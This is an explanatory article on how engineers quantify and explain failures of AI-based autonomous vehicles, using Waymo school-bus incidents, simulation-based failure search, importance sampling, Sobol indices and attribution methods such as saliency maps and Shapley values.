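# Quantitative Explanations of Failures in AI-Based Autonomous Systems

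## What does it take to explain an autonomous system's failure?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without step-by-step human control. Driverless cars, drones and many mobile robots are examples. Most of these machines now rely on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters that a training procedure fits to example data. People call these networks black boxes because an engineer can print out every parameter and still not know why a car braked late. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues explain in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) that the networks are too large, and their computations too abstract, for anyone to interpret their outputs directly.

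To explain an autonomous system's failure, engineers and investigators compare failure rates in rain and in dry weather, rerun the event in a simulator with one object removed, or score how much each patch of a camera image affected the braking command. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as information that gives someone a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome in a form they can understand. A quantitative explanation puts a number on that reason. The number's meaning depends on the question being asked, and "why did it fail?" can mean at least four different things.

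### How the system works

For about two decades the standard design was a pipeline of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range finder) gather raw data, and a localisation step matches the data against a map to find the car's position. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist at a certain distance and speed. Prediction forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed that leave enough room, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

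Each module in the pipeline relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error can affect every later step. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misread traffic light, which can lead to a wrong path and then a collision, even though planning and control worked correctly on the information they had. Information is also lost between modules. An object detector, for example, typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), engineers may tune a perception module on detection scores that have little to do with how well the car then plans. But the pipeline helps investigators, because they can inspect what each module passed to the next. If a cyclist is missing from the object list, they can start with perception.

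End-to-end networks remove most of those handovers. One learned model maps sensor data to steering and acceleration, and training adjusts all of it together. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989. It fed a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser image of 8 by 32 points into 29 hidden units, and its 46 output units gave the direction to steer. Newer systems differ mostly in scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. Some newer systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and text into actions and can also output reasons in words.

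The label "end-to-end" covers a range of designs, including some that keep recognisable parts for perception and planning but train them jointly for the final driving behaviour. Kapse warns that with all of these designs, it is often difficult to say where an error came from. When Omeiza and colleagues reviewed research on explanation in 2021, most of it dealt with single neurons or single networks, and only a handful of studies dealt with a complete system such as a car.

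Both designs fit one short mathematical description, which Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, use for any machine of this kind. Write ξ for the state of the system (for a car, its position, heading, steering angle and speed) and env for its surroundings. Then

z = h(ξ, env),  u = g(z),  dξ/dt = f(ξ, u, env).

The sensors h produce an observation z, the controller g turns it into an action u, and the physics f determines how the state changes. The new state produces a new observation, and the loop repeats. This loop is one reason failures are hard to explain. A small steering error changes what the camera picks up a moment later, so by the time of a crash the network may be responding to a situation its own earlier outputs created.

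### Failure and the operational design domain

A failure is a run in which the system breaks its specification. Elimelech and colleagues define a function, *status*, that takes a run's whole trajectory and its surroundings and returns 1 if the run met the specification and 0 if it did not. A later paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), lets the function return different negative numbers for different sorts of failure, such as hitting one obstacle rather than another. A failure need not cause damage. For example, a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus whose red lights are flashing has failed if its specification includes traffic law, even when no child is near.

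An autonomous system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as weather, road type and speed, in which it is supposed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the standard wording from the engineering society SAE International, which defines the ODD as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". In ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, a low-speed shuttle might have an ODD of fixed city routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system might have one of four-lane divided roads in dry weather only. The European aviation regulator applies the idea to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), and most researchers treat the ODD as a space with one dimension for each condition.

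An ODD exit occurs when at least one actual condition passes a limit of the ODD. Too much rain is therefore an exit even if visibility is excellent. Under the guidance in University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers should show that the vehicle detects when it is outside its ODD and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would remove the word "violation" for such cases from United Nations guidance on automated driving. That seems right, since an exit can happen without anyone breaking a rule, for example when rain gets heavier during a trip.

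An ODD exit and a failure can each happen without the other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a system outside its ODD may merely perform less well, without any danger. A system can also crash while still inside its ODD. One reason is that the limits engineers state for a vehicle do not always match the limits of the data that trained its networks. For example, an ODD may permit driving at dusk when the training images include hardly any dusk.

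### Four questions in one

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has had trouble with school buses since the autumn of 2025, and the case shows that "why did it fail?" can mean very different things.

Identifying the conditions under which failures are common requires evidence from many runs. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past a school bus's extended stop arm. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

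It can be hard to say which component caused a failure, as Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified its own car as blocking a school bus when it was waiting for the bus, and the car drove on. The change was in prediction, but it did harm only because the software ranked clearing the way above staying put. Waymo's engineers corrected that ranking, and all 3,067 affected cars had the new software by 17 November.

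Eight weeks later, on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of the incident. The car stopped for the bus, and its software sent a human remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The board had not yet determined a probable cause, but this appeared to be a different failure mode (a group of failures that happen in a similar way) from the one behind the recall. By November 2026 NHTSA was reviewing 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents had come after Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency has yet to establish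 whether the repair was inadequate or something else was also going wrong.

To determine whether a system was outside its operational design domain (ODD), an investigator has to know which limits applied on the day of the failure. On 12 January the weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight, so nothing in the board's account points to an ODD exit. But these limits can change. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) is a recall letter about 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations, which in effect narrowed the ODD, though the letter does not use the term. The same wet road could therefore be inside the limits in March and outside them in May.

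### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Talk of causes runs together three kinds of claim, and the assistant's "No" can serve to separate them. Suppose an analyst wants to know what such answers have to do with cars passing school buses. (The tallies and reruns that follow are hypothetical.)

An association is a pattern in the records. The analyst collects every stop at which a car's software sent this question and compares how often the car passed the bus after a "No", P(pass | answer = No), with how often it did so after a "Yes", P(pass | answer = Yes). A large gap would help predict violations, but it would not show that the answers cause them. Low sun might hide the flashing lights from both the assistant and the car's own cameras, and then "No" and passing would occur together even if the answer had no effect on the car.

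An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value and reruns the system to see what changes. The analyst now simulates the same stops twice, first with the answer set to "No" in every stop and then with it set to "Yes", and compares the results. This comparison gives the average effect of the answer across all those stops. Elimelech and colleagues would write the first setting as [answer ← No], where the arrow means that the analyst fixes the value, so low sun can no longer influence it.

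A counterfactual is a changed version of an actual event. The car did pass the bus that morning at about 7:55. Would it have waited if the assistant had answered "Yes", with the same light, the same bus and the same cars going by? This is the but-for test, which Elimelech and colleagues credit to the philosopher David Lewis: A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. (The test breaks down when two causes were each enough on their own, which is one reason researchers have refined it.)

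The three questions can have different answers. A "Yes" might keep the car in place in 99 of 100 simulated stops, yet on one particular morning the car might have left anyway because its software wrongly classified it as blocking the bus. Counterfactuals are also the hardest to check, because someone has to reconstruct the event. Elimelech and colleagues simplify this by assuming that only the surroundings vary, so the same scene always produces the same run. On a real road, sensor noise and other drivers' reactions also vary, so the best available answer is often a probability.

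### Access to the system, and one event against many

How far an analyst can explain a failure depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, they can give the system inputs and observe what it does, but cannot see what happens in between. This is enough for interventions. Yaacov and colleagues need only a simulator that takes in a scene and returns a trajectory. They remove an obstacle, rerun the simulation and check whether the car still crashes in the same way. By repeating this, they find small sets of obstacles that reproduce the crash (sufficient explanations) or whose removal stops it (necessary explanations).

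Internal access means that the analyst can read, and perhaps change, the system's internal data, such as the object list, the forecasts, or the activity of individual units in a network. Waymo's engineers could trace the autumn failures to a change in prediction because the software was theirs. Outsiders seldom have internal access, and Elimelech and colleagues note that it may be impossible to instrument a proprietary system. A school district with video from its buses has less than black-box access because it cannot rerun the car. Internal access is also more useful in a pipeline than in an end-to-end network, because an object list can be read directly, while the activity of a hidden unit can't be interpreted until someone works out what it represents.

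The number of events matters as much, because a failure rate needs a denominator, such as miles driven or trips taken, and a single crash does not have one. Elimelech and colleagues make the same distinction between two theories of cause. Type causality is forward-looking and concerns general, often probabilistic rules derived from many cases, while actual causality is backward-looking and concerns which of the many things present produced one event.

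Failure rates alone are not enough to determine what caused a particular failure. Suppose delivery robots fail on 1 trip in 10,000 in dry weather and on 3 in 10,000 in rain, that the trips are otherwise alike, and that rain never prevents a failure. Then rain causes about two of every three failures that happen in rain, and the third would have happened anyway, but we can't identify which failures are which from the rates. We also can't infer how often something causes failures from a single case. Reconstructing one robot's crash may establish that a fallen branch caused it, but not whether branches cause a tenth of all crashes or almost none.

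### An invented example: the shuttle and the trailer

This invented case lets us apply different measures to the same facts. A driverless shuttle, travelling in rain at dusk, hits a trailer parked partly in its lane. The shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) sets limits on rain, visibility and speed.

| Condition | ODD limit | At the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | at most 4 mm/h | 6 mm/h |
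| Visibility | at least 150 m | 180 m (from the log) |
| Speed | at most 40 km/h | 32 km/h (from the log) |

An engineer would need the records of many trips to find out how often shuttles of this type hit things at dusk or in rain. She would need a rerun to find out whether this shuttle would have got through if the trailer had stood clear of the lane, and access to the shuttle's internal data to find out whether perception missed the trailer or planning misjudged the gap. From the table, she can answer only the question about design limits. The shuttle was outside its ODD because the rain was heavier than the ODD allows.

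The table does not show that the rain was to blame, because the shuttle might also have hit the trailer on a dry evening. The fading light may have mattered more, or the shuttle may handle half-blocked lanes badly in any weather. None of the three limits concerns light or parked trailers.

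## Under which conditions does the system fail?

To find out whether rain or fading light makes collisions more likely, the shuttle's engineers have to count failures over many trips, including dry trips and daytime trips. Road trials seldom provide enough data, because failures are rare and engineers can't control the weather, so they do most of this counting in simulation.

### Counting failures in random runs

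The simplest approach is Monte Carlo simulation, in which engineers draw the conditions of each run at random and count how many fail. Let x be everything that varies from run to run, such as the rainfall, the light, the paths of other vehicles and the sensor noise at each moment, and let p(x) be how likely each combination is in real use. The failure probability is the chance that an x drawn from p makes the system fail. The fraction of runs that fail is an estimate of this probability.

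Suppose the engineers simulate 1,000 shuttle trips in each of four combinations of weather and light. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

| Failures per 1,000 runs | Day | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 10 |
| Rain | 6 | 60 |

Two failures in 1,000 runs is a rate of 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, only one in 40 batches of 1,000 runs would contain two or more failures; if it were at the top, two or fewer would be equally rare. The six-to-two split in daytime failures is weak evidence that rain matters by day, because eight failures would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time even if rain made no difference. The 60-to-10 split at dusk is far too uneven to be due to chance.

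The rarer a failure is, the more random runs it takes to estimate its probability. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a probability of about 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs to estimate with an error of 10%. For a system that fails once in 10,000 trips, that is about a million runs.

Engineers can sometimes estimate a system's failure rate from less data by counting the failures of its components. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. The paper estimates their miss rates as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002,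 so that a sensor with no observed misses is not given a miss rate of zero. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach that estimate by testing the whole car as a black box, BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. But the component method assumes that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. If heavy spray blinds the camera and the lidar together, the real rate could be much higher.

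### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search, usually in simulation, for conditions that make the system fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an optimisation problem. Engineers choose a cost function that measures how close a run came to failure, and an algorithm changes x to lower the function's value until it passes the threshold for failure. For collisions, the function is usually the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles got to each other. More complicated rules need a more general measure, such as a "robustness" score. If two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, for example, the score is positive while they obey the rule, shrinks as they get close to breaking it and turns negative once they do.

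This kind of search needs only black-box access and can find failures in hours that random runs might not find in years. However, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that these searches tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Many of the failures they find are also unfair. For example, an algorithm that controls another car and is rewarded for collisions will soon learn to swerve into the vehicle under test.

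Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, filter out unfair failures by checking every collision against a safe distance. Their formula allows for both cars' speeds, braking at 5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a margin of 5 m. A car doing 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s needs 61 m. If the other car cuts in closer than that, they discard the collision as invalid. They first train an adversary, a program that drives the other car, and reward it for valid collisions. A second algorithm then replays the adversary's manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. On two driving controllers in a simple two-dimensional highway simulator, the combination found 60–70% more valid failures than the adversary alone.

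Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for likely failures. It trains an adversary that picks a disturbance at each time step, such as an error in where the car perceives its neighbour to be. In the version Corso and colleagues describe, the adversary's score at each step is log p(a), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and the adversary is penalised if the run ends without a failure. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary does best when it causes a failure through the series of disturbances with the highest combined probability.

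### Recovering the true failure rate

Because a search makes failures common on purpose, the share of its runs that fail is not the system's failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. Engineers draw N runs from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are frequent, and then weight each failure by how likely it is in reality compared with how likely q made it:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · fail(xᵢ)

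Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. A failing run that is 50 times more likely under q than under p counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as every failure that can happen under p can also happen under q.

In the small four-cell example, the engineers gave each combination a quarter of the runs (q = 25%), but real trips are not spread so evenly. Suppose it rains on 20% of real trips and 25% of all trips happen at dusk, independently of the weather.

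| Condition | Failures | Share of real trips | Weight p/q | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 2 | 60% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rainy day | 6 | 15% | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Dry dusk | 10 | 20% | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Rainy dusk | 60 | 5% | 0.2 | 12.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 28.4 over 4,000 runs, a failure rate of 0.71%. Without weighting, the 78 failures would give a rate of 1.95%.

Large weights are a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. One more failure on a dry day would raise the shuttle's estimate by about 8%, while one more at rainy dusk would hardly change it. In bad cases, a few heavily weighted runs determine the result, so Corso and colleagues advise checking whether the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of runs. The ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real probability, but engineers would need to know the failure probability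 already to construct it. Practical methods approach it in stages. In the cross-entropy method, engineers repeatedly refit q to the worst runs so far. In multilevel splitting, they break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one run in ten comes within 5 m of another vehicle, one in ten of those comes within 1 m, and one in ten of those ends in contact, the failure probability is one in 1,000, but each step only requires finding events that occur one time in ten.

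None of this helps if p is wrong. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reviewed 45 studies that searched a space of scenario parameters and found that only nine used realistic distributions. The others assumed that every value in a range was equally likely, which works for finding a failure but not for estimating how often it happens. The choice of parameters matters too. When engineers reduce a recorded traffic scene to a few numbers, such as an initial gap and a constant deceleration, they add assumptions about everything in between. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) proposes simulating both the recorded scene and its simplified version to check whether both give the same pass or fail result.

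### Dividing the variation among conditions

The four cells clearly differ, and engineers will want to know how much of the difference comes from rain and how much from dusk. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, answer this with shares of variance. For an output Y and a condition Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

which is the variance that remains after averaging over every other condition, as a share of the total. The total-effect index

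Sₜᵢ = E[Var(Y | all conditions except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

also includes every interaction in which Xᵢ takes part. An interaction is an effect that two conditions have together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

For the shuttle, Y is the failure rate in a cell, and the four cells have equal weight. The mean is 1.95%, and the variance is 5.55 (in squared percentage points). Averaged over day and dusk, the rate is 0.6% in dry weather and 3.3% in rain. Each is 1.35 points from the mean, so the variance due to rain is 1.35² = 1.82. Averaged over the weather, the rate is 0.4% by day and 3.5% at dusk. Each is 1.55 points from the mean, so the variance due to dusk is 1.55² = 2.40. The remaining 1.32 is due to the interaction, because rain adds 0.4 points by day but 5 points at dusk.

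| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rain alone | 1.82 | 33% |
| Dusk alone | 2.40 | 43% |
| Rain and dusk together | 1.32 | 24% |

The total-effect index is 57% for rain and 67% for dusk. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

These shares depend on how often each condition occurs as well as on the shuttle itself. With the same four failure rates but the realistic mix of trips from the importance-sampling example, rain's share falls to 24% and dusk's to 35%, while the interaction's share rises to 40%.

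The shares also describe failure rates, which are averages over many runs. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) instead applies Sobol indices to the yes-or-no outcome of each run. Measured this way, weather and light together explain only about 3% of the variance in outcomes across the shuttle's 4,000 runs. Even at rainy dusk, 94% of trips succeed, and whether a particular trip fails depends mostly on things that vary within a cell, such as sensor noise and traffic. The 43% attributed to dusk therefore describes differences in failure rate between the four cells, not the share of crashes that dusk caused.

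Interactions between conditions tend to matter more as failures get rarer. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows this with a toy system that fails when the sum of three independent random inputs exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises and failure becomes rare, the sensitivity index for all three inputs acting together grows, because an extreme sum usually needs several inputs to be high at once. An engineer who varies one condition at a time in a well-built system may therefore find that no condition seems to affect failure.

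When conditions are correlated, as rain and dusk may be in a northern winter, there is no single way to split the variance among them. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) uses a larger set of indices to separate a condition's direct effect from the effect it has through its association with others. It can estimate first-order indices for any number of conditions, but total-effect indices only when there are few. Shapley values, which divide shared effects by averaging, are another option.

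Computing time is a limit even when the conditions are independent. A standard sampling scheme takes N(d + 2) runs for d conditions. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), which deals with radio links between vehicles and roadside equipment, sets N at 8,192. With ten conditions, that would be 98,304 runs. The computing time is trivial for the equations in that paper, but a detailed driving simulator may need most of a minute per run.

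### Grouping failures into modes

A successful search can leave engineers with hundreds of failing runs, many of them near-duplicates. To find the failure modes, they need a measure of similarity between runs and an algorithm that clusters similar runs.

Humeniuk and colleagues convert each collision into a sequence of events, such as "cut-in, then braking", and link it to the sequences most like it. They then use a community-detection algorithm to find densely linked groups. For each of the two controllers, this reduced about 200 distinct failures to about 12 modes, few enough to examine by hand. This kind of clustering groups failures that look alike, even if their causes differ. If two shuttles clip a trailer at low speed, one because perception missed it and the other because planning misjudged the gap, an algorithm that compares only events would put them in the same mode.

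Principal component analysis (PCA) works on numbers instead of events. Suppose each failing run is a list of 100 numbers, the error in another vehicle's perceived position at each of 100 time steps. PCA finds the pattern of errors along which the runs differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Engineers can then summarise each run by its scores on the first few patterns, or components, and use a clustering algorithm to group runs with similar scores. The explained variance measures how much of the original variation the summary keeps. If three components explain 95% of it, the failures differ mainly in how strongly they show three patterns.

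### A commercial truck

Until recently, researchers had tried these searches almost entirely on simple academic driving programs. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics applied two of the searches to a commercial system for self-driving trucks, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The noise grows with distance, and its standard deviation along the road is 2 m for a vehicle 50 m ahead.

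One of the two search methods was AST, with an extra penalty that grew with the miss distance when a run ended safely. The other, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), starts with 500 random noise patterns and keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to produce more patterns like those, and the cycle repeats.

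| Method | Runs | Ended in collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | 3.9 hours |

The truck had no failures in 2,000 runs, which is good evidence that it is capable, especially since a simple textbook driving model crashed in 40.1% of random runs. But at 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or one collision in every 670 such cut-ins. Narrowing that range by random simulation alone would be slow, since a million runs at the same pace would take about a year and a half.

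The other two percentages measure the search, not the truck's risk. When Warner and colleagues raised AST's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 during tuning, the share of runs that ended in collision dropped from 96% to 3%, although the truck and the scenario had not changed. They did not reweight their results into a real-world failure probability. Such a probability would have described a truck with poor sensors, because they deliberately set the noise at the largest errors that a safety specification might allow.

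DiFS found far fewer collisions than AST, but they were more realistic. The noise that caused them was about as probable as the noise in ordinary random runs, whereas the noise patterns in AST's collisions were much less likely. Four of the nine DiFS collisions were physically unavoidable by the end, since the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². The other five were classified as planner failures.

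To look for failure modes, the engineers applied PCA to 300 failures from AST and found three clusters. They then reversed the analysis to turn each cluster into a typical noise pattern, called an "eigenfailure", and fed these patterns back into the simulator. The patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. This is stronger evidence than the clusters alone because the engineers intervened, adding the noise themselves and observing that the truck crashed.

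I would still not treat the three modes as a full account of how the truck fails.

The first three components explained only 40% of the variance among the failures. All the failures came from AST, which according to the paper tends to repeat one kind of failure, and the analysis left out the more varied DiFS collisions. A leftward error in the perceived position produces the collision, yet AST first pushed the error to the right, which helped only to satisfy its scoring rule. Some of the patterns PCA recovers therefore come from the search method.

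### Weak subsets of perception data

For perception networks, engineers can look for failure conditions without a driving simulator. They run the network on a large set of labelled images and search for subsets, often called slices, in which its error rate is well above average. A slice is useful only if its images share a recognisable feature. The set of all images the network got wrong has an error rate of 100% but doesn't explain the errors. If the slice is half-hidden pedestrians in dark clothing, engineers know what kind of data to collect more of.

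Few image collections have labels for clothing or occlusion. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) take dimensions from a system's ODD and use CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to label each object automatically. A second algorithm then searches combinations of these labels for subsets on which the vision model performs poorly.

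Wrong labels can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 10% of the rest, but only 60% of the pedestrians whom CLIP labels "dark clothing" are wearing it. The miss rate in the labelled group is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, and the problem looks milder than it is. If engineers check a sample of labels by hand, they can work backwards to the 30%. The simple version of this correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true, since a blurred figure in the distance is hard for both networks.

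Some weaknesses do not fit a list of labels. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the description, which is kept only if errors become more common as the fit improves. In tests against weak subsets defined by human experts, an average of 73% of the ten objects the method ranked highest for each subset belonged there, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. Extra training on all bicycle images raised a detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while training that gave more weight to partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6. This suggests that the subset was a real weakness and that engineers could act on it.

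In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), a detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in high-risk street images (87.3%) than in random ones (95.5%), even though far more of the high-risk images counted as "critical failures" (98.5% against 34.0%). The study scored 1,000 images for risk, using signs such as small pedestrians, crowds and people close to vehicles, and compared the 200 riskiest with a random set of 200. An image counted as a critical failure only if the detector missed a pedestrian *and* the image had a risk score above zero. Since 634 of the 1,000 images scored zero, a random set could reach only about 37% on average, even if the detector missed someone in every image. One likely reason for the lower miss rate in the high-risk set is that several of the risk signs depend on the same detector finding a person, so an image in which it saw nobody often scored zero.

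Hüger's more useful proposal is to report how much evidence there is for each subset. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes and three showed glare, so the study supports no conclusion about either. Zhang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a purely statistical search may miss a failure that hardly ever appears in the data.

### Conditions nobody varied, and the single crash

This limit is stricter in simulated runs, where a condition that never varies has a Sobol index of zero, whatever its real effect. If the shuttle's engineers ran all 4,000 trips at 32 km/h, speed would explain none of the variance, even though a slower shuttle might have stopped in time. If no trip included a trailer parked partly in the lane, they could not estimate how much the trailer mattered, alone or in combination with rain. More runs of the same kind would not help. The engineers would have to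 identify speed and parked trailers as conditions that might matter, then vary them in the simulation.

The counts also don't show what caused the shuttle's collision. At dusk, rain raised the number of failures from 10 to 60 per 1,000 trips. If the simulator models rain realistically, the same reasoning as for the delivery robots implies that rain caused about five of every six failures at rainy dusk, but this collision could be one that rain did not cause.

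## Which inputs did the model respond to?

Trip counts can't explain why the shuttle hit this particular trailer, so its engineers examine the moment in the log when the shuttle was starting to brake. They want to know which parts of the input led to the braking command. To find out, they can compute an attribution, which is a set of numbers that divides an output among the inputs that produced it. The several methods for computing attributions measure different things, so they can give different results for the same network and image.

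Suppose the network can pick up two cues from the trailer, its side and its reflectors. The engineers hide one or both in a simulator and record the braking command. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

| Visible to the network | Braking command |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 m/s² |
| Side only | 1 m/s² |
| Reflectors only | 0 m/s² |
| Both | 3 m/s² |

Both cues, the side and the reflectors, were visible in the actual image, and the shuttle braked at 3 m/s². The reflectors cause no braking by themselves but add 2 m/s² when the side is also visible, so it isn't obvious how much of the braking to attribute to each cue.

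### Gradient saliency

A saliency map shades each pixel of a camera image by how strongly the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The usual measure is the size of the gradient, |∂u/∂zᵢ|, where u is the braking command and zᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. An engineer with access to the network's internals can compute it for every pixel in one backward pass, so a map takes little more computation than running the network once.

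To apply this to the trailer, let s and r be the visibility of the side and the reflectors, each from 0 to 1. The formula u = s + 2sr matches all four rows of the table. Its gradient is 1 + 2r for the side and 2s for the reflectors, or 3 and 2 when both are fully visible. These values are how fast the braking would fall if one cue began to fade. They are not each cue's share of the braking, since they add up to 5 and the shuttle braked at only 3 m/s².

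A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. If the shuttle were already braking as hard as it can, slightly dimming the reflectors would not change the braking, even if hiding them completely would halve it.

Another limit of saliency maps, noted in *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is that they show where the important region is but not what in it mattered. A map may highlight a traffic light or a pedestrian without showing whether the light's colour or the direction the pedestrian was facing affected the decision. Some maps hardly depend on the network and merely trace the edges in the image, so engineers need separate tests of whether a map can be trusted.

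### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a network with n inputs, let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S keep their actual values and the analyst removes the rest. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what input i adds when it joins S. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore an input's average contribution over every order in which the inputs could appear.

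Two inputs can appear in two orders. If the side appears first, it adds 1 m/s² and the reflectors then add 2. If the reflectors appear first, they add nothing and the side then adds 3. The side's Shapley value is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the reflectors' is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The two values add up to 3 m/s², and the 2 m/s² that requires both inputs is split equally between them.

The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so a scene with 20 objects has more than a million. In practice, engineers estimate Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

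### The choice of baseline

Networks generally need a value for every input, so "removing" an input means replacing its value. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) distinguishes two common ways to do this: substituting a fixed reference value, such as zero or the mean, and averaging the output over a range of values. The reference value is called the baseline, and Shapley values always divide the difference between the actual output and the baseline output among the inputs.

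The trailer's values of 2 and 1 assume a baseline in which neither cue is visible. Other baselines give very different values.

| Baseline | Braking at baseline | Side | Reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue visible | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Side visible, reflectors dark | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Side hidden, reflectors visible | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average over recorded images | 0.96 | 0.42 | 1.62 |

In the last row, the side of a trailer is visible in 80% of recorded images and the reflectors in 10%, independently of each other. The network is the same in every row, but the side is the more important cue in two rows and the reflectors are more important in the other two.

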